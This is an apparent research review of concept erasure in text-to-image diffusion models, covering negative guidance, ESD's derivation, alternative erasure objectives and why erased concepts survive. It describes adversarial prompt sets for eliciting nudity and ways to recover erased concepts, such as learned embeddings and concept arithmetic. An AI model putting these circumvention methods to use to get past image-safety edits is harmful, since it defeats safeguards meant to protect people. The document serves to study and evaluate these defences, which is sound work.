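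Exact agreement is the extreme case. Jain and colleagues measured the distance between the two predictions throughout sampling and found that it fell below 1.0 with a probability of 0.39 for adversarial prompts and 0.10 for harmless ones. They therefore added a second component, which nudges the noisy picture so that two similar predictions become more similar and the picture falls back on the unconditional prediction. A weighting factor switches the nudge off when the predictions are far apart. They call the combination TraSCE.

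On one set of 95 adversarial prompts for nudity, a detector found nudity in 34.7% of the pictures made with ordinary negative prompting. Unconditional anchoring alone reduced this to 11.6%, and the full method to 2.1%. Image quality on harmless captions hardly changed, but the time per picture rose to 14.3 seconds. Suppressing whole objects had larger side effects. The share of pictures in which a classifier found the unwanted object fell to 0.06%, while accuracy on the other object classes dropped from 78.2% to 55.8%.

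### Deciding when and where to push

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, object to the odds in Dynamic Negative Guidance for two reasons. The odds are sensitive to small errors when the probability is close to 1, and the probability is hard to define for free text. In CIFAR-10, "not an airplane" means one of the nine other classes, but "not nudity" has no such list of alternatives.

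Their method replaces the probability with a score based on

‖ε(x, prompt) − ε(x)‖² − ‖ε(x, prompt) − ε(x, concept)‖².

The score is high when the prompt changes the prediction a lot and brings it close to the concept's prediction. If the score is below a threshold, the sampler doesn't change the picture. If it is above the threshold, the basic rule makes the smallest change that brings the score back down to it, though in practice Choi and colleagues make the change stronger. They tested several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with published sets of adversarial prompts meant to produce nudity. The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector found nudity, then the Fréchet Inception Distance between each method's pictures and the original model's for harmless captions.

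| Method | Ring-A-Bell (shortest prompts) | P4D | MMA-Diffusion | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 92.6% | 85.4% | 94.9% | – |
| Constant negative prompting | 21.1% | 33.8% | 45.3% | 51.7 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.1% | 22.5% | 13.9% | 56.0 |
| TraSCE | 16.8% | 29.1% | 49.0% | 57.1 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 1.1% | 2.6% | 16.4% | 36.1 |

Dynamic Negative Guidance clearly beats the constant push on two of the three sets, though not on image quality. TraSCE does far worse here than in the tests by Jain and colleagues, who reported 2.1%, 4.0% and 16.6% on the same three sets. The two groups used different detector settings. The choice of sampler also affects the results, since Choi and colleagues measured 13.9% for TraSCE on P4D with another sampler, instead of 29.1%. Comparisons within one laboratory are therefore safer than comparisons between papers.

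A method can also get a low detection rate by ruining the pictures. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that yes-or-no detectors often classify meaningless noise as safe. They used a vision-language model to sort pictures into four groups, including one for pictures that no longer match the request. On one set of nudity prompts, 45.6% of the pictures from RECE, which edits the weights directly, fell into that group.

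Their own sampling method divides a broad concept into narrower ones and pairs each with a harmless alternative, such as "naked body" with "clothed person". Once the prompt's bracket points in nearly the same direction as the concept's, the method pushes away from each narrower concept and towards its alternative, but only in the parts of the picture that match that narrower concept. The alternative plays the same role as the second concept that made negation well defined for energy-based models. On 151 adversarial nudity prompts, 97.4% of the pictures were safe or only partly problematic, compared with 70.9% for the best earlier sampling method in the test. For prompts about illegal activity, the figure was only 46.7%. When the method pushed at every step instead of waiting for this alignment, its average over seven harmful concepts fell from 73.6% to 63.8%.

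### The knowledge that the sampler uses

All the methods so far take the direction of the push from a diffusion model's own prediction for the concept. *EGLOCE* (Ahn, Yoon and Baik, 2026) instead uses CLIP, a separate network that measures how well a picture matches a text. At each chosen step, it estimates the finished picture and computes two energies for it. One rises as the picture becomes more similar to the unwanted concept, and the other falls as the picture becomes more similar to the prompt. It then adjusts the noisy picture three times to lower both energies.

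Ahn and colleagues added this procedure to four existing methods. With RECE, the share of successful attacks on one prompt set fell from 12.7% to 2.5%. With SAFREE, which filters the unwanted concept out of the prompt's numerical representation, the success rate of P4D attacks fell from 40.0% to 36.0%, and to 26.7% with seven adjustments per step. But Erased Stable Diffusion did slightly worse on two of the five prompt sets. For removing churches, the classifier's detection rate fell from 90% to 70% with Safe Latent Diffusion but stayed at 60% with SAFREE. The removal of artistic styles hardly improved, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to CLIP's insensitivity to brushwork. They also note that tiny changes can lower the CLIP score without visibly changing the picture.

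EGLOCE steers using a second network's knowledge of the concept, but the generator keeps its own. The other methods depend on the generator's knowledge, and the newer ones get better results by using more of it. Constant negative prompting uses the concept prediction only to set the direction of steering. Dynamic Negative Guidance and Concept Removal Guidance also use it to set the strength, and the method of Kil and colleagues uses it to determine when steering starts.

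None of these sampling methods changes the generator's weights. Jain and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an operator can add or drop a forbidden concept by editing a line of text. But anyone who has the weights can run the model without the negative prompt, and it will draw churches as well as it did before.

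## How does training put negative guidance into the weights?

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the network itself to steer away from a concept, so it doesn't rely on a negative prompt that a user could leave out. Gandikota and colleagues designed it for models whose weights are public. The first release of Stable Diffusion included a filter for explicit images that anyone with the code could easily disable.

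### From the ratio to a training loss

ESD starts from ratio negation. The edited model should generate image x with a probability proportional to p(x)/p(c|x)^η, where p is the original model's distribution. The score of this distribution is

∇log p(x) − η · ∇log p(c|x).

The second gradient corresponds to the guidance bracket, so in terms of noise predictions this becomes

target = ε(x) − η · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)].

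If ε′ stands for the edited network, the training loss is

‖ε′(x, c) − target‖².

In the last step, the loss changes the prediction for the prompt c, a choice the mathematics doesn't require. The ratio describes everything the model generates, so it would seem to imply a new unconditional prediction, ε′(x), instead. The loss trains the network to respond to the word "church" as the original network would respond to an instruction to avoid churches.

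Training uses two copies of the network, one frozen and one trainable, and repeats four operations:

1. The trainable copy starts from random noise with the prompt "church" and stops partway, leaving a noisy picture x.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in x twice, with the prompt and without it.
3. The training program combines these two predictions into the target.
4. It adjusts the trainable copy so that its prediction for "church" moves closer to the target.

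The frozen copy supplies all the information about churches, so nobody has to collect pictures of them. For the pixel in the earlier examples, the frozen copy predicts 0.20 without a prompt and 0.30 with "church". At η = 1, the target is 0.20 − (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.10.

If the trainable copy computed its own target, the difference between its predictions with and without the word "church" would have to equal −η times itself. Only a difference of zero satisfies that condition, so training would settle on a network that ignores the word. A frozen copy keeps the target on the opposite side of the unconditional prediction from the frozen copy's prediction for "church".

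According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), the ESD loss is the main erasure term in many later methods, and training usually lasts only 100 to 200 iterations. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), for example, runs ESD for 200 iterations with η = 1.

### Which layers to train

A prompt enters Stable Diffusion through its cross-attention layers, which convert each word into a key and a value. The network compares the key with features of the half-finished picture to determine where the word applies, and the value sets what the word contributes there. The remaining layers work on the picture itself. Gandikota and colleagues generated two similar pictures of cars, using the word "car" in only one of the prompts. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word, while the self-attention layers, which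 relate parts of the picture to each other, contributed in both cases.

They therefore proposed two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts that users request by name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u trains only the other layers and suits concepts that should disappear whatever the prompt says, such as nudity. When they erased "Van Gogh", ESD-x mostly preserved images in other artists' styles, but ESD-u removed parts of the style from those images too. On the 4,703 test prompts described earlier, many of which do not mention nudity, ESD-u reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

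### Why the edited model behaves like a negatively guided one

Suppose that training succeeds perfectly and has no side effect on the unconditional prediction. Then, for every noisy picture x,

ε′(x, c) = ε(x) − η · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)] and ε′(x) = ε(x).

A user now gives the edited model the prompt c at guidance scale s. The sampler computes

ε′(x) + s · [ε′(x, c) − ε′(x)].

By the two conditions, the bracket equals −η · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)], so the guided prediction is

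ε(x) − sη · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)].

This is the original model's prediction under negative guidance of strength sη. If both models start from the same noise and use the same sampler, they produce identical pictures. At s = 7.5 and η = 1, the strength is 7.5. For the example pixel, the edited model gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, and the original model with negative guidance gives 0.20 − 7.5 × 0.10 = −0.55. The clean pixel is about 1.04, slightly beyond white.

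So the derivation starts from the ratio at η = 1, but the user samples with an exponent of 7.5. Gandikota and colleagues also trained models with η = 3 and η = 10, which correspond to strengths of 22.5 and 75. In the one-dimensional example, the ratio already had no valid distribution for much of the sampling process at a strength of 7.5. This may be one reason why, as *Set You Straight* (2025) reports, a model with "cat" erased by ESD often produces visual artifacts or pictures unlike its normal output for that prompt.

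The algebra also implies that a negative prompt could undo the edit. If a user asks the edited model to avoid "church", the sampler subtracts a difference whose sign training has already reversed, so the two minus signs cancel. The pixel's prediction becomes 0.20 − 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = 0.95, the same as the original model's for an ordinary church request. In the ideal case, the edited weights would contain the direction towards churches with its sign reversed. A real network meets the conditions only approximately, so the negative prompt might not bring churches back in practice.

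The proof concerns negative guidance that starts from the unconditional prediction. The usual negative prompt replaces that prediction with the concept's own, which works badly when the main prompt also names the concept. Gandikota and colleagues compared ESD-x with this kind of negative prompting by asking 13 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by a given artist. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21, compared with 2.22 when the artist's name was used as a negative prompt and 1.12 with ESD-x.

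### Where the two part ways

Training may stop before it reaches the target. At the start, the gap between the network's prediction for c and the target is (1 + η) times the bracket. If training closes a fraction f of this gap, the edited model acts like the original under negative guidance of strength

s · [f(1 + η) − 1].

At η = 1, this is zero when f is one half, so the word "church" has no effect on a half-trained model. When f is below one half, the word still steers the model toward churches, but more weakly than before training. This could partly explain what Lu and colleagues saw when they trained ESD for 200 steps. As they strengthened the edit, the pictures for the erased concept came to resemble pictures made without a prompt and then changed little.

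Negative prompting and ESD also differ in how they affect other prompts. With "church" in the negative prompt box, the sampler pushes away from churches even if the user asks for a village street. The ESD loss sets no target for village streets, so any effect on them comes from the weights that all prompts share, and nobody chooses how far it spreads. The spread helped with the prompts that led to nudity without mentioning it, but it also did damage. When Gandikota and colleagues erased one object class with ESD-u, average accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2%.

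The unconditional prediction can also drift, because the loss doesn't constrain it. ESD-u trains layers that the network uses with or without a prompt, and even ESD-x can shift the prediction because a blank prompt also passes through cross-attention. Guidance magnifies the drift. If ε′(x) drifts by δ while the prediction for "church" still matches its target, the guided prediction changes by (1 − s)δ, or −6.5δ at s = 7.5. A drift from 0.20 to 0.18 would move the example pixel from −0.55 to −0.42. The drift would also affect every other prompt, since they all use the same unconditional prediction.

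Some later methods deliberately train the unconditional prediction. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) combines ESD's target at η = 1 with a separate loss for this prediction. *ACE* (2025) pulls the unconditional prediction towards the unwanted concept. Because guidance moves a sample away from the unconditional prediction, it then also moves the sample away from the concept under any prompt. *ACE* acknowledges the risk that the concept may appear in pictures made without a prompt.

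Some newer models no longer use a guidance scale. *Haste Makes Waste?* discusses SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell, whose makers trained them to produce the guided prediction in one pass so that they need only a few sampling steps. The sampler no longer multiplies the bracket by s, so the proof does not directly apply. *Haste Makes Waste?* also finds that this training makes the direction of ESD's push less accurate.

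Finally, an operator can delete a negative prompt, but undoing ESD requires the original weights or some way of changing the edited ones. This was the context for the 2023 claim that even a user with the weights could not get around the erasure, though in the body of the paper Gandikota and colleagues wrote only that users could not do so easily. The claim was reasonable as a comparison with filters and negative prompts, but it no longer holds as a general statement. Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who both worked on the ESD paper, later worked on the study by Lu and colleagues, which places ESD among the methods that avoid a concept without destroying it.

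### Other targets

ESD is one of several anti-generation objectives, which are training losses that make a model's outputs for a concept less likely or point them elsewhere. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a general form for many of them:

‖ε′(x, erased concept) − ε(x, replacement)‖².

The simplest choice of replacement is another prompt. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call it the anchor concept and recommend one that includes or resembles the erased concept. To erase Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, they used "cat" as the anchor. They had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 pictures from them with the original model, and then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. Training adds noise to each picture and moves the prediction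 for the Grumpy Cat prompt towards the prediction for the cat prompt. Training takes about five minutes per concept. To save memory, they compute the target with the network being trained. This is safer than it would be for ESD because the target depends on "cat", which training is meant to leave unchanged.

If "building" is the anchor for "church", a perfectly trained model treats the two words as synonyms. It does not push away from churches, so a request for a church will still produce one as often as a request for a building does. But the target is always a proper distribution, because it consists of pictures the original model already makes. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) points out that with anchors, as with ESD, the target can be far from the original concept, and reaching it then takes large weight changes that can harm other concepts.

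Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced, makes a similar substitution without iterative training. It edits the matrices W that turn text into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. For erased concepts c_i with target outputs v_i and preserved concepts c_j, it minimises

Σ ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + Σ ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖².

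This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the best W directly, in under a minute. The rest of the network stays unchanged. The target v_i is the old output for a general word such as "art" when erasing an artist's name, and the old output for a blank prompt when erasing nudity. If a preserved word has almost the same numerical representation as an erased one, no matrix can satisfy both terms, and the formula returns a compromise.

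Gradient ascent increases the network's error in predicting the noise in pictures of churches, without specifying a replacement. A trained network is already near a minimum of this error, where the slope is almost flat and nearly every change to the weights increases the error. The objective therefore barely determines which wrong prediction the network learns or when training should stop. Lu and colleagues used 500 pictures per concept and stopped after 60 steps for most concepts, since longer training damages the whole model. Kumari and colleagues tried a version that capped the error and penalized changes to the weights, but it still harmed related concepts more than their anchor method did.

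Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, identify a further problem with training in reverse. Diffusion models and variational autoencoders, another type of generator, give only a lower bound on an image's probability. Raising the bound forces the probability up, but lowering it need not lower the probability. When Heng and Soh lowered the bound for images of the digit 0 to make an autoencoder forget them, the model kept producing 0s and got worse at the other digits.

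Selective Amnesia trains the model to associate the concept's name with substitute pictures, such as random pixels or something harmless. The paper proves that a perfect fit to the substitutes cannot raise the average log probability of the original pictures under that name, and that this average falls further the more the substitutes differ from the originals. Two further terms in the objective protect everything else the model has learned. One replays pictures of other concepts that the model made before this training. The other penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its importance for the model's outputs.

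Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, work with the weights directly. They first train a copy of the model to generate more of the concept, without using prompts. The task vector is the resulting change in the weights, and they subtract a multiple of it from the original model:

edited weights = original weights − k · (fine-tuned weights − original weights).

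This calculation uses no prompt, so the edit is not tied to the concept's name, but it also doesn't specify what the model should output. This makes k hard to choose, so Pham and colleagues search for many different inputs that make the original model produce the concept and tune k against all of them.

The objectives that do specify an output would give different results for the example pixel, as the table shows. It assumes that each objective is met exactly, the unconditional prediction stays at 0.20, the prediction for "building" is 0.24, and s = 7.5.

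| Edit | Prediction for "church" | After guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Anchor concept "building" | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| UCE with a blank prompt as the target | about 0.20 | about 0.20 |
| ESD with η = 1 | 0.10 | −0.55 |

Only ESD takes the prediction past the unconditional one.

### The same target for pictures made of tokens

Autoregressive image models build a picture as a sequence of tokens, which are coded pieces of the image, in the way a language model builds a text. At each position, the network gives every possible token a score called a logit, and a standard function turns these scores into probabilities. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, apply ESD's formula to the logits z:

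target logits = z(no prompt) − η · [z(c) − z(no prompt)].

A logit is a log probability plus a constant, so the target probabilities are proportional to

p(token)^(1+η) / p(token|c)^η.

This is ratio negation for one token at a time. Because the list of tokens is finite, the total is finite and the target is always a valid distribution. The target still favours whatever least resembles the concept. Suppose the only tokens are red, white and green, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% without a prompt and 60%, 30% and 10% with the prompt "Coca-Cola logo". At η = 1, the target gives red about 2%, white 10% and green 87%. White loses about two thirds of its probability to green, even though it was equally likely with and without the prompt.

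The two predictions have to refer to the same unfinished picture. In a diffusion model, this happens automatically because both start from x. An earlier autoregressive method, EAR, compared predictions that followed two separately generated sequences. Shakibania and colleagues found that this damaged the model's pictures well before it erased the Coca-Cola brand. Their method, Obliviate, generates one sequence with the unwanted prompt and uses it for both predictions. It also trains on every position in the sequence at once, which produced visible erasure within 20 steps, while training on isolated tokens had produced none after 40.

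Obliviate was compared with negative prompting on three models. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, the nudity detection rate for the model Liquid was 91.6% originally, 35.8% with a negative prompt and 3.2% with Obliviate. The gap was much smaller for Janus-Pro on another set of nudity prompts, where the rate was 18.5% with a negative prompt and 18.1% with Obliviate. Guidance collapse probably explains part of the difference on Ring-A-Bell, because the negative prompt replaced the blank one.

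The wording used for a concept strongly affected how well training erased it. Training with "Coca-Cola logo" reduced detection of the brand in pictures from Emu3-Gen from 98.7% to 4.1%, while training with a description of white handwritten lettering on a red background reduced it only to 91.2%. For nudity, a longer description worked better on all three models, perhaps because no single word covers the concept.

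### Rewards instead of targets

Flow models such as FLUX don't predict noise, as diffusion models do, but a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which a noisy picture should change. The ESD loss also works with velocities. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes one such method, EraseAnything, which adds a penalty on the network's attention to the concept's name. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) drops the target and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results without specifying how to get them.

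The model generates a group of eight pictures, other networks score them, and training makes the pictures with above-average scores more likely. For nudity, the reward is

neutral score − 2 · sensitive score + similarity to a harmless version of the prompt.

A nudity detector supplies the first two scores. A picture rated 0.9 neutral and 0.1 sensitive gets 0.7 before the similarity term is added, while one rated 0.2 neutral and 0.8 sensitive gets −1.4. For objects and styles, the reward is only the picture's similarity to the prompt without the concept.

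Some training batches use a second reward, given when pictures for unrelated prompts still match those prompts and resemble reference images. The program uses these batches more often when the average erasure reward is high and less often when it is low. Training without the second reward failed to erase gas pumps, leaving the detection rate at 88.8% of its original value, while training with it reduced the rate to zero.

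On FLUX.1 Schnell, ESD reduced the number of exposed body parts a detector found across the 4,703 test prompts from 602 to 419, and *FlowErase-RL* reduced it to 53. ESD may be at a particular disadvantage because guidance is built into this model. *FlowErase-RL* doesn't need a frozen copy of the model to identify churches, because its knowledge of the concept comes from the networks that score the pictures. No formula connects its result to negative guidance of any particular strength. Because the reward depends only on finished pictures, a network that steers away from churches would earn the same score as one that can no longer draw them.

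## Why might the concept survive the training?

A concept might survive ESD for three reasons. First, the loss covers only the prompt used in training, which can be proved mathematically. Second, the effects of edits tend to stay close to that prompt, and researchers have measured how far they reach. Third, guidance for the concept may follow from guidance for other concepts, though this is mostly an assumption that holds for some concepts and fails for others.

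### The loss covers one prompt

ESD's derivation changes p(x), but its loss constrains only the prediction for the prompt c. As a toy example, suppose a model was trained on only two prompts, "church" and "village", which were equally common. Churches appear in 90% of its pictures for "church" and 30% for "village", so they appear in 60% of its pictures for a blank prompt.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a picture belongs to the prompt "church" is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75 if it contains a church and 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.125 if it doesn't. At η = 3, a strength that Gandikota and colleagues also tried, ratio negation gives church pictures a weight of 0.6/0.75³ = 1.42 and all other pictures a weight of 0.4/0.125³ = 204.8. Church pictures then make up 0.7% of the total weight.

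If this change applied to p(x), as in the derivation, churches would appear in 0.7% of the pictures made with a blank prompt. That figure is the average over the two prompts, so neither prompt could produce churches more than 1.4% of the time. But the loss sets the 0.7% only for the prompt "church". If the model stores its answers in a table with one row per prompt, training can change one row and leave the others alone:

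| Prompt | Original model | Ratio applied to p(x) | ESD loss met exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "church" | 90% | at most 1.4% | 0.7% |
| "village" | 30% | at most 1.4% | 30% |
| blank | 60% | 0.7% | 60% |

The model in the last column fully minimizes ESD's loss and still draws churches for the other prompts. It is also inconsistent, because its two prompts now average about 15% while the blank prompt still gives 60%. In the original model, the two figures agree because training fitted all the predictions to the same pictures. The network's design doesn't force its output for a blank prompt to match the average of its other outputs.

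*Dark Miner* (2024) describes the same gap for real models. The probability that a model generates a concept depends on every prompt a user might enter, while the training objective covers only the prompts the developers chose. Many methods also train the model to keep its old output for a list of other prompts. If "village" is on that list, this training also preserves the churches in village pictures.

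The toy model proves that a model can satisfy the loss and still keep the concept. Real models may not do so, because a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, and changing its output for one prompt can change its output for others.

### How far an edit reaches

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured this spread with 25 object classes in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and buildings. They erased one class at a time from Stable Diffusion, generated 500 pictures for each of the 25, and used a classifier to count how many showed the right object. Erasing "English springer", a breed of spaniel, reduced that class's score to zero and sharply reduced the scores of the other dog breeds. Most of the other classes hardly changed, but oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) got worse whichever class the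 researchers erased. The original model had drawn those two correctly only about 60% of the time.

Bui and colleagues mapped the erased name to a blank prompt or another concept, while ESD's target lies beyond the blank prompt. They found the same local pattern with all seven kinds of replacement they tried, so the pattern probably doesn't depend much on the target.

A concept can survive a local edit only if some part of it lies beyond the edit's reach. If the edit reached exactly as far as the concept did, locality would be ideal, so locality alone does not mean that the concept survives.

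In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in the noise predictions. After ESD erased "nudity", the prediction for "naked" had also moved far from its original value, but the predictions for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" had moved much less. In the original model, the prediction for "naked" was already close to the one for "nudity", and the other three were further away. The smaller shifts are weaker evidence that the concept survived than they may seem, because a model can respond normally to "impure" without drawing anyone naked. But the edited model still produced nudity about 20% of the time on a set of ordinary prompts that had always produced it in the original model.

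In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) compared five erasure methods on EraseBench, a set of over 100 concepts. This is the clearest test of whether erasing a concept also affects other words for the same thing. For each erased concept, they also tested synonyms or subtypes, which should disappear with it, and similar concepts, which should stay. They generated ten pictures for each of at least ten prompts per concept and used CLIP to check whether the pictures showed what the prompt named. The table gives the share of correct pictures after erasing "cat". Receler adds small layers after the cross-attention layers and trains them against adversarial prompts. AdvUnlearn uses ESD's objective but also trains on adversarial prompts.

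| Prompt | Original | ESD | Receler | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 100% | 14% | 5% | 19% |
| kitten | 100% | 29% | 2% | 87% |
| tabby | 99% | 38% | 5% | 19% |
| British Shorthair | 90% | 47% | 14% | 37% |
| lynx | 94% | 75% | 12% | 74% |
| tiger | 100% | 94% | 27% | 99% |
| panther | 84% | 42% | 15% | 77% |

ESD weakened every word for a cat, but it weakened the more specialised words less. It also halved the score for panthers, about the same reduction as for British Shorthairs. Broadening the edit in every direction would therefore have removed more panthers along with the remaining cats. Receler worked on the other words for cats, but it also lowered the score for tigers to 27%. No method affected pictures of houses or hot air balloons.

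Under AdvUnlearn, "kitten" kept 87% while "tabby" fell to 19%, even though "kitten" is about as close in meaning to "cat" as any word. Similarity of meaning alone therefore doesn't determine how an edit spreads. These scores may also understate how many cats survived, since a picture of some other cat might not count as a British Shorthair.

Receler does better when the results are averaged over ten animals. It reduced the score for synonyms from 90% to 20%, compared with 51% for ESD, and the scores for similar animals fell about equally under the two methods, from 85% to 65% and 66%. ESD's mismatch was worse for artists than for cats. Descriptions of an erased artist's style that left out the name still worked 62% of the time, down from 81%, while the score for similar artists, who were not targets for erasure, fell from 69% to 40%.

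Erasing a category may not remove its members. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, erased "vehicle" with ESD and then asked for particular vehicles, such as a car or a red car. A classifier found a vehicle in 94.0% of the pictures, compared with 95.7% before the edit. The figure stayed above 80% for nine of the 11 categories they tested. They also found that erasing variants such as "red couch" and "large couch" one after another suppressed couches better than erasing them all at once. Locality doesn't explain this difference, because both procedures covered the same prompts. After a joint erasure of 63 variants, the edited models still drew couches.

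Experiments support locality well, but as a tendency with exceptions. This tendency is strong enough to explain why a concept can survive after training erases its name, but too irregular to predict which words will still produce the concept.

### What other prompts imply

The rule for "and" from Liu and colleagues assumes that concepts are independent given the image. Under that assumption, the guidance bracket for a combination is the sum of the brackets for its parts. An edit can therefore change the prediction at one prompt while the original value can still be inferred from predictions at others. Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, confirmed this experimentally in models edited with ESD and similar methods.

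This consequence also depends on the edit being local. If it had changed all the related predictions consistently, they would together imply the new value instead of the old one.

Additivity is much less secure than locality, because it requires independence, which often fails. *Diffusion Models with Double Guidance* (2025) points out that two concepts are generally not independent given a noisy image. Suppose a noisy picture is equally likely to become a church wedding or an empty meadow. "Church" and "wedding" each have a probability of 0.5, so if they were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25. It is actually 0.5, because in this example they always occur together. The correct bracket for the pair is therefore the same as the bracket for either concept, and adding the two brackets gives twice the correct value.

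Better training would not necessarily fix this. *CoInD* proves that when attributes are correlated in the training data, standard training violates the required independence, because a model that fits the data perfectly reproduces the correlation.

In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) prove that adding score differences combines concepts correctly if each concept changes its own part of the image and leaves the rest looking like a shared background. A part can be a region of the picture or another feature, such as a colour channel. In their tests on computer-rendered scenes, yellow objects combined correctly with blue, cyan and magenta objects, but not with brown, grey, green or red ones. In the successful pairs, the two colours differed from the grey background in separate channels.

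The choice of background matters too. Bradley and colleagues could combine several objects at chosen positions when they measured the differences from an empty scene. When they measured them from the unconditional distribution, as ordinary guidance does, the combination often contained no objects. Every training picture in that test held exactly one object, so the model had never seen two together. Combination worked again, with some artifacts, when the unconditional scenes held one to five objects. Stable Diffusion's training pictures are probably more like these scenes, but nobody has shown that they meet the conditions of the proof.

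Additivity remains an assumption for arbitrary text prompts, but its failures do little to keep the concept erased. For the original value to survive, additivity only has to hold approximately for some of the combinations that involve the concept. To rule out survival, a developer would have to show that additivity fails for all of those combinations, or that the edit also changed the related values.

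### Can shared weights finish the job?

The best reason to expect more from ESD is that a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change its predictions for others. The drift in the unconditional prediction is one sign of this. *All but One* (2023) treats the drift as a threat to the model's other abilities and adds a penalty to limit it, but the drift could help erasure, since it might extend the edit to prompts that training never used.

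Gandikota and colleagues found evidence of such spread even with ESD-x, which changes only the layers that read the prompt. They erased descriptions of the Eiffel Tower that didn't name it, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and then asked for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 pictures, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. They concluded that the method responds to the meaning of a prompt and doesn't overfit to its exact words. That seems right, but the edited models still drew the tower nearly half as often as the original did.

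ESD-u is a harder case for the argument because it changes the layers that help to draw a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. In the toy model, this would be like changing all three rows at once. However, the loss still depends only on the row for "church". The layers that ESD-u trains don't receive the prompt directly, but they receive features that the cross-attention layers have already changed in response to it. They can therefore learn to behave differently for "church" than for a blank prompt, and the loss doesn't penalise this difference.

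Gandikota and colleagues tested both versions on prompts that tend to produce sexual images but often don't mention nudity. The table shows the average probability of unsafe content after they erased "nudity", according to two classifiers, and the drop in classification accuracy on ten unrelated kinds of object.

| Edit | Unsafe content | Accuracy lost on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | – |
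| ESD-x, η = 3 | 0.23 | – |
| ESD-u, η = 1 | 0.16 | 7% |
| ESD-u, η = 3 | 0.12 | 14% |
| ESD-u, η = 10 | 0.08 | 34% |

At the same strength, ESD-u left about half as much unsafe content as ESD-x, so changing the layers that act without the prompt does extend the edit's effect. This counts against a strict version of the locality premise. But some unsafe content remained even at η = 10, where the edit also made the model much worse at drawing objects such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Part of the improvement at that strength may come from the model drawing everything less well.

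The results for single objects vary just as much. Of the ten classes that Gandikota and colleagues erased with ESD-u, "French horn" came closest to disappearing. Its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, and accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 75.8% to 49.4%. The edit for "church" left most of the churches in place and did the least damage to the other classes, whose accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 71.6%. Because weights are shared, an edit can have wide effects, but it may impair other objects before it removes the rest of the concept.

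## Can the concept be recovered while the weights stay fixed?

Training that changes a model's response to the word "church" can leave much of its ability to draw churches intact. In recovery tests, researchers look for this remaining ability by keeping the edited model's weights fixed and changing something else, such as the text input, the image the sampler starts from, or the sampling itself. If the model draws churches again, the concept was not erased for every input. It is harder to tell whether the weights still hold knowledge of churches, because the new input may have supplied some of it.

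### Looking for a better word

Before a diffusion model uses a prompt, software turns each word into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Words account for only a tiny part of the possible vectors, so a researcher can search outside the vocabulary for a vector that makes a frozen model reproduce a few example pictures. This technique, textual inversion, was meant to let users add their own concepts to a model.

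In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) applied it to seven erasure methods, which to their knowledge were all those published for Stable Diffusion by September 2023. Five change the weights. One of these, Forget-Me-Not, trains the cross-attention layers to attend less to the concept's name. The other two methods, negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion, act only during sampling. The table gives average class accuracy over ten kinds of object. The unedited model scored 77.9%.

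| Method | Erased name | Learned embedding |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| Anchor concept | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Negative prompting | 28.6% | 76.2% |

Average accuracy across the seven methods rose from 9.9% to 57.9%, but results varied widely between objects. With Forget-Me-Not, learned embeddings recovered parachutes 93.4% of the time but never recovered a church. With ESD, accuracy for cassette players reached only 6.2%, but this doesn't show that the erasure succeeded, because the unedited model reached only 6.4%.

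Artistic styles could also be recovered. Fifty participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture matched an artist's style. Images from the edited models averaged 1.31 when the prompt named the artist and 3.7 when it used a learned embedding instead.

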